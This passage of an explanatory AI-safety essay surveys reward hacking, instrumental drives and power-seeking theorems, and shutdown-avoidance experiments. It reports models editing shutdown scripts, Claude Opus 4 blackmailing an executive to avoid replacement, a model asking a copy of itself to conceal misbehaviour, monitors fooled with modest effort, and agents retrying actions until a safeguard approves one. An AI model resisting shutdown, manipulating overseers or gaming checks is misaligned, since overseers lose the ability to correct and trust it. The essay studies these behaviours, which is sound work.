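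METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. Training against the model's written reasoning might have taught it to hide its intentions, but OpenAI had avoided this and had shared incidents from its own monitoring. METR thought these practices would also have exposed any worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But a future model with fewer visible faults would be harder to judge, because training may have taught it to avoid detection. In one incident, the current model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

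Monitoring can also fail. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher, playing the part of an AI, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, but an AI that can plan without writing anything down would leave no such notes to read.

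Some evidence suggests that models that learn to cheat on tests may also misbehave in other ways. *School of Reward Hacks*, published by Mia Taylor and colleagues in August 2025, trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a flawed scoring rule. The trained models cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid shutdown, although the examples included neither. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour.

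One possible explanation is that the model learns to act like a generally dishonest character, because its training text seldom contains people who cheat at everything and are otherwise trustworthy. However, Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate finished examples of cheating, and a model that discovers a trick through reinforcement learning might generalise from it differently.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked for signs of reward hacking in the training process. Each training step moves the model's weights in some direction, and they found that the main directions changed much more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in ordinary runs. They then removed the part of each update that fell outside the directions seen in a clean run. In experiments on mathematical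 reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts, without necessarily preventing it, and better preserved performance on the real task. The method depends on having a clean run for comparison.

An interest in the score can also lead a system to act well outside its test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises METR's findings, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

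### Instrumental goals

Nobody's stated goal included breaking into another company's computers. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that such behaviour should be expected from systems with a wide range of goals. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources unless its designers take special precautions. He described these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other goals.

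Suppose a robot's goal is to win as many chess games as possible. It expects to play 1,000 more games and win 60% of them, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. Its expected number of wins is therefore 0.9 × 600 = 540. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to play ten games, its expected number of wins rises to 0.6 × 990 = 594, so disabling the switch serves its goal better. The calculation would be the same if the goal involved bottles instead of chess.

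By the same reasoning, a robot would usually resist a change to its goal, because it evaluates the change by the goal it has now. For example, if the owner of a robot designed to win at chess reprogrammed it to play draughts, it would win no more chess games.

AlphaZero also has the goal of winning at chess, but it has no reason to protect its power supply because its only actions are legal moves and its model of the world contains only the board. Omohundro's conclusion applies only to an agent with a goal that extends into the future, a model of the world that includes its off switch, and some action that affects the switch. A language-model agent that can run commands on its own computer might meet all of these conditions.

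Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument in 2021. A small example shows how it works. An agent can shut down, which leaves it in the state "off" forever, or stay on and then move to A, B or C and remain there. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 orders. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that maximizes the reward of its final state stays on in the other 18. With n final states to choose from after staying on, instead of three, it stays on for a fraction n/(n + 1) of the orders.

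Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as, roughly, the average value an optimal agent can get from it across many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" is worth 0.5 on average. Staying on is worth 0.75 on average, since the agent can choose the largest of three such rewards. In this sense, an agent that stays on has more power because it has more options.

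The general theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The environment has a suitable symmetry. In the example, one can swap "off" with A, B or C in the list of rewards, so no final state is special.
- For conclusions about final states like this one, the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

"Most" in this theorem refers to possible reward functions, not to those that people would choose. A designer could give "off" a reward of 10 and the agent would shut down at once. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has also argued that the result depends on how we imagine goals being drawn at random. According to Clark, Gallow still finds a bias toward keeping one's desires and choosing options that leave more choices open, but not toward survival. Clark answers that, whatever the distribution of goals,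 an early shutdown lowers the chance of achieving any goal that takes time. Clark is right that this gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the argument doesn't establish how strong the incentive is or whether other considerations outweigh it.

A more basic objection is that trained systems are not optimal planners. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answered it in 2022 by extending the result to a broad class of agents that need not be optimal, provided that changing their settings can direct them toward different outcomes. But Turner argued the same year, in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that a trained agent need not aim at its reward. Reward strengthens whatever produced it, as it did in Minsky's SNARC, and the result of training may be a collection of habits. A theorem about most reward functions therefore doesn't show what goals most trained networks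 have.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered all the goals that fit an agent's training. They argued that an agent that had learned one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that training produces an agent with a goal, which is disputed.

Clark argues that even a correct goal might not be enough. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise the total welfare of 8 billion people, and ten of them can override the agent. Killing people would defeat the goal, but manipulating the ten overseers would at most eliminate their own welfare, which is about a billionth of the total if everyone's is equal. If the agent expects an override to lower total welfare by even 0.1%, it has an incentive to prevent them from ever overriding it.

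The calculation requires an agent that is certain of its goal and its own competence. An agent that thought the overseers might be correcting a real mistake would value the override. The goal must also be a plain sum of welfare. If it included people's right to make their own decisions, or treated manipulation as a harm in itself, controlling ten overseers could count as a much greater harm.

### Tests of shutdown avoidance

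In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would interfere with their own shutdown. The basic experiment went like this:

1. A model works through a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer where it can run commands.
2. After the third problem, it gets a warning that the computer will shut down when it asks for the next one.
3. It finds the script that carries out the shutdown, and could edit the script.
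4. The researchers check whether the shutdown works.

In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 prevented a shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, examined the models' reasoning and concluded that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to complete the problems, and the shutdown would have stopped them. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models they tested complied every time.

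Palisade then ran many more variations, with newer models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models still interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to, up to 97% of the time in certain conditions. The wording and position of the instruction made a large difference. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

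Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against a survival instinct, but weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument. His chess robot doesn't value survival either. It avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its task, much as the models' reasoning described. The result does show that the tendency can be weak enough for one clear sentence to remove it. It would be useful to test the same warning after a model has finished all its problems. If the model then left the script alone, the unfinished task would be the likely cause of the earlier tampering.

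In Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models would do this in ordinary use.

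The models may also have recognised the story as a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model were merely acting out a dramatic script, one might expect the opposite. But a model's statement that a scenario is real is weak evidence of what it would do in a real company, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

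Neither experiment can show whether a model has a lasting aim to keep running. Clark considers it an open question whether today's most capable systems internally represent shutdown as something to avoid. Researchers could investigate this by varying how much of a task remains when the warning arrives, and testing whether any internal signal that predicts resistance changes with the amount of work left.

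## Designs that change the form of the goal

Some researchers would respond to reward hacking and resistance to shutdown by changing the kind of goal an agent has, rather than by writing a more accurate score. They would limit the goal, leave the agent unsure of it, remove some of the comparisons it requires, or do without a goal.

### Good enough instead of best

In the mid-1950s Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued against the idea of maximising. He said that people and firms lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house might set a minimum of £200,000 and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating the probability of every future offer. She raises the minimum if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

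Simon used satisficing to describe how people decide, but it appeals to safety researchers because a satisficer has a point at which it can stop. If Wiener's bottle factory had a target of 1,000 bottles a day, it would have no reason to make 5,000. But a satisficer treats all plans that meet its standard alike. If buying glass and stealing it would both yield 1,000 bottles, it may do whichever it finds first. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions that a satisficer might also build a maximiser to do its work, because maximising is a very effective way to meet a standard.

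### Choosing at random among good actions

The post summarises a proposal by MIRI's Jessica Taylor, the quantiliser, which keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour. It works like this:

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best 10%, or some other share.
4. Choose among those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

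Consider again the scorer that rates answers correctly from 0 to 10, apart from the one worthless answer in 1,000 that tricks it. A quantiliser would get these results:

| Share of answers kept | Chance of picking a trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Best 10% | 1% | 9.4 |
| Best 1% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Best 0.1% | 100% | 0.0 |

Keeping 10% gets most of the benefit of the score and leaves only a small risk. The risk has a general limit. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and q the share kept. The quantiliser's probability of choosing a is at most D(a)/q, so

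expected harm ≤ (expected harm of ordinary behaviour)/q

Keeping the best 10% can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and keeping the best 1% by at most 100. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point with a heap of apples. If only one is rotten, picking at random is very likely safe, while picking by a bad rule may select the rotten one.

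Choosing the highest-scoring of n ordinary answers has a similar limit, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a system that draws only one action from the distribution of a good person's actions is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more actions makes both more likely.

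A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* compares quantilisation with the penalty, weighted by β, that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during training on human comparisons. The penalty gives a weaker guarantee. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores a single point higher than another, the best policy multiplies the odds of choosing it by e^10, or about 22,000. A quantiliser limits how much more likely any answer can become, however high it scores.

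The guarantee depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is. If 2% of ordinary actions are disastrous, keeping the best 10% allows up to a 20% chance of disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are also a problem. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and an ordinary person would take each with a probability of 1/20. They would complete the plan once in 64 million attempts. A quantiliser that kept the best 10% at every step could make each step ten times as likely, and so complete the plan once in 64 attempts. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution of them.

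*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the designer's true goal into a stated score and an unstated remainder. It identifies another condition for quantilising to give the best guarantee, which is a limit on how much good the remainder can do. Without that limit, ordinary behaviour may be acceptable on average only because a few actions have huge unstated benefits, and the quantiliser may discard those actions.

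Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was supposed to reach the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third let a pinball player gain points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Standard reinforcement learning exploited all three flaws, and the quantilisers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only with the hopping robot, when they kept the best 1% of demonstrations, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory didn't predict where the method would be most useful.

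*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they reduce performance too much. It looks more favourably on limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to look. For example, a model that writes tests and then writes code to pass them could learn to write easy tests. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues prevented this by rewarding each step without regard to later results and adding an overseer's approval of the step to the reward. This requires the overseer to recognise a bad step when it happens.

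Even a quantiliser needs a utility function to rank its actions, so a more radical proposal, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, tries to do without one.

### Keeping two quantities in balance

An agent with several targets can fail even if each is easy to reach alone. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each task. In one task, the model had to hold two quantities at their targets while random changes pushed them up or down. At every step it chose how much to add to each, then received the new readings and its rewards as text. The rewards fell if a quantity went too high or too low.

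Both models could usually hold one quantity steady. With two, they often began well and then added far too much of one. In one trial, GPT-4o mini increased its additions to the second quantity from 10 to 15, 20 and 25 within a few steps. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target.

In another task, the model could divide up to 10 units per step between two quantities, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave them all to the first quantity, which ended at 1,076 while the second ended at 154. A hint to balance the two helped a lot, though some trials still failed.

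Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity, or may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. Copying explains the additions of 10, 15, 20 and 25 rather well, because a system that only continued number patterns would produce the same sequence. To test this, an experimenter could hide the model's earlier actions, leave the readings visible, and see whether the drift still occurs. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) also reports that models sometimes stopped correcting random changes, in one case for both quantities at once, which looks more like neglect than maximising.

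The published examples illustrate failures but don't establish how common they are. They also come from models far weaker than those of 2026. In an earlier study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. No model sustained the resource in all five runs of all three scenarios, though larger models such as GPT-4o did better than small ones. Researchers should repeat both experiments with current systems before drawing conclusions about them.

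### Machines that are unsure of the goal

A bounded goal can still be wrong, and an agent that is certain its goal is right has no reason to accept correction. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a no-go result for ordinary reward maximisers. The result applies when the agent earns no reward after shutdown, can rewire its reward to more than twice the normal maximum, and earns positive reward in some disastrous states.

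Stuart Russell's alternative is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. It has to learn from what the person says and does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to shutdown. A robot has a plan and three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch.
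- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait, so that the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot's incentive to wait is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, the average loss she prevents.

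The robot treats the human's decision whether to switch it off as evidence about its plan, which gives it a reason to keep its off switch without valuing shutdown for its own sake. It has no similar reason to allow a power cut, because a power cut is no more likely when the plan is bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

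which is more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 35%. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 5.1 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0% |

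At 99%, the robot overrides someone who is wrong only one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s is how steeply the probability that the person allows the plan rises with the plan's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Learning more about her usually shrinks σ², so a robot that learns well may gradually lose its reason to defer.

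A machine sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The same calculation that makes the car ignore a toddler could make a more capable machine ignore an adult. Designers can't solve this just by making the machine less certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), like the original study, finds that a robot with too much uncertainty asks the person so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who signals her preferences to the robot. In that model, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to defer to a fallible person, but it isn't always enough.

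Even a perfectly rational person may know less than the machine. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved that a machine with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, although it fully shares the person's goal. Letting the two communicate never lowers the value they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the machine defer to the person less often.

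### A mistake in the machine's model of the person

The table assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when a programmer gets them wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for this kind of assistance game. In his example, a risky plan is worth 2 to one kind of owner and −50 to another, equally common kind. A cautious plan is worth 1 to both. The robot doesn't know which kind of owner it has. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error makes it value the risky plan at 54 for the second kind of owner instead of −50.

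A faulty machine expects to gain either 2 or 54 from the risky plan, so it prefers that plan whatever the owner says and ignores even an order to shut down. It is uncertain about the owner, but the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the owner is of the second kind, so she loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since she can never gain more than 2 from the game, she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

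Carey then assumed that the machine must obey a shutdown order, whatever it calculates. The owner can order the cautious plan and shut the machine down if it starts the risky one. This arrangement yields 1 in the 90% of cases without a fault and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. It fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order applies.

One repair is to give the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would have got by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if getting round the switch reduces the machine's reward at all, but fails if it increases the reward even slightly, perhaps because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else. The error in the example is deliberately simple, and a learning system might notice a mistake that obvious. But people want an off switch mainly for unexpected failures, and a guarantee that depends on a correct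 model doesn't cover those.

### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley, who had argued that capable agents needn't have complete preferences, proposed designing an agent with incomplete ones. His agent prefers the more successful of two runs of the same length. It has no preference between runs of different lengths, so it doesn't prefer to be shut down earlier or later.

Suppose a robot makes machine parts and will run for either one hour or two. If it leaves its switch alone, the two are equally likely. It can also spend some time blocking the switch, which guarantees two hours.

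| | Parts if it runs for one hour | Parts if it runs for two hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Block the switch | 8 | 18 | 18 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch because 18 is more than 15. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length, and it leaves the switch alone because that is better in both columns. It won't give up anything to change the probability of a longer run, but it still tries to make as many parts as possible in the time it has.

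In 2024 Thornley and four colleagues trained simple agents of this kind. The agents moved around small grids, collecting coins, and could press a button to delay the end of the round. Ordinary training rewards the total number of coins, which often teaches an agent to press the button every time. Thornley's team instead rewarded the share of available coins the agent collected, and reduced the reward if it kept choosing the same length over a series of rounds.

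A simplified version with two rounds shows why the agent learns to vary its choice. Collecting all the available coins earns 1 in each round, but only 0.9 in the second if the agent chooses the same length as in the first. An agent that always makes the same choice gets 1.9. The agent can't remember the first round, so it can't deliberately switch lengths. If it chooses each length half the time, it repeats itself half the time and averages 1.95, which is the best it can do. In the experiments, the agents learned to choose between lengths at random and still collected nearly all the coins available at each length.

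This shows that training can produce the behaviour in a very simple setting, but it isn't yet evidence about an agent that understands its off switch and can make long plans. Random choice in training may also not carry over to unfamiliar situations, since the agent could learn a habit about buttons instead of a lack of preference about time.

Thornley's rule also leaves a case like Carey's unsolved. If the robot could use pieces of its switch to work faster, blocking the switch might yield 11 parts in one hour and 21 in two. The robot would then block it, because blocking is better for both durations. Thornley can reply that resisting shutdown will usually use some resources, which seems reasonable, but the rule doesn't stop an agent from removing its switch when doing so brings even a small gain for every duration.

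John Wentworth and David Lorell made a deeper objection in 2023, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to make them more complete. For example, the patient whose preferences required one score for length of life and another for health might be offered one of two swaps, with equal probability. The first adds 3 to her length score and takes 1 from her health score, and the second does the opposite. She doesn't prefer either swap to keeping her current scores. But if she commits in advance to accepting whichever she is offered, both scores rise by 1 on average. After enough commitments like this, she acts as if she had a single utility function.

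The objection applies only to an agent that can foresee its choices and bind itself to a policy, and training that rewards the gap may counteract the tendency to close it. Whether Thornley's agent would find such commitments about its own shutdown worthwhile depends on the exact rule it follows under uncertainty. An experiment could test this by letting a trained agent choose a fixed policy for itself before a long series of tasks.

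### Prediction without action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose removing the goal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, led the work. The proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that answers questions by estimating probabilities. It has no task to complete in the world and chooses no actions.

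One use they propose is to check the actions of AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to change some settings on a hospital's computers, and the people in charge allow actions with at most a 1% chance of harm. The Scientist AI has three theories of how the computers work:

| Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
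| 10% | 30% | 3.00% |

The total is about 3.3%, so it blocks the action. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate 0.1% and allow the action. Bengio and colleagues stress this kind of uncertainty because an overconfident predictor would be a poor safeguard.

A predictor can still affect the world, since publishing an election forecast may change the result. A system that learned to prefer forecasts that come true could start to influence events. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective independently of real-world interactions and ask the system about imaginary worlds in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They expect extra computing power to bring such a system closer to the correct probabilities, whereas in a maximiser it may increase the harm from a badly chosen goal. Their paper is a research plan, so it offers reasons to expect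 safety rather than test results.

The usual reply is that people will turn a useful predictor into an agent. A company could use it to estimate the probability that each of 1,000 business plans would double profits, then have a short program carry out the plan with the highest probability. The combined system receives observations, chooses actions and maximises a number, even if the predictor inside it does none of these things. Designing experiments raises the same problem if a laboratory robot carries them out automatically. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would push developers to build agents, because an agent saves its users work and can choose which information to collect. The history of language models supports his argument, since developers first trained them to predict text and later gave them tools and tasks.

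Bengio and colleagues propose the safeguard because they don't expect everyone to stop building agents. But a capable agent could keep trying versions of a harmful action until the safeguard approved one. If the safeguard wrongly approved one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tried 1,000 versions would have about a 63% chance of getting one approved. Limiting the number of attempts and reporting repeated refusals to a person would help. The software around the predictor would have to do both, so the case for a pure predictor depends partly on who controls that software.

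### Roles instead of preferences

All these proposals except the predictor still depend on what somebody prefers. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong basis for aligning AI. People's preferences can be incomplete, change over time and depend on how someone asks about them. They are also a poor substitute for the reasons and values behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could negotiate and accept.

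The designer of a system that assigns hospital appointments could collect comparisons from patients and fit a single score to them, but the score might let a large group's mild convenience outweigh one patient's urgent need. Under a role-based design, patients, doctors and managers would instead agree on rules, for example that urgent cases go first, nobody may pay to move up, and patients can see why they are waiting. They could accept these rules even if they disagreed about what makes a life go well.

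Having a system follow the standards of its role suits systems that serve many people, because designers don't have to compare different people's utilities. But designers still need a way to train the system to follow those standards. Roles can also conflict, as when a patient asks an assistant to hide information from a doctor, and new systems may have no established role to copy. Developers can write rules for such cases, but they often train a model to follow them by having another model score its answers. Training then rewards a higher score again, and the system may learn to score well without following the rules.

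One practical reason to keep utility is that somebody has to decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, and a number makes that decision explicit enough for others to check. Abel and colleagues have reservations about the reward hypothesis, but they credit it with organising the research that led to many of reinforcement learning's best-known results.

Changing the shape of a utility function can also prevent some failures. Suppose a system can divide 10 units of effort between accuracy and privacy. If its utility is the sum of the two, 10 and 0 is as good as 5 and 5. If its utility is the sum of their square roots, the even division scores higher, at 4.5 compared with 3.2. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers often combine objectives by adding them, which would help to explain why their models neglected one. A function of this kind still lets enough accuracy make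 up for any loss of privacy. Where that is unacceptable, the designer also needs a fixed limit.
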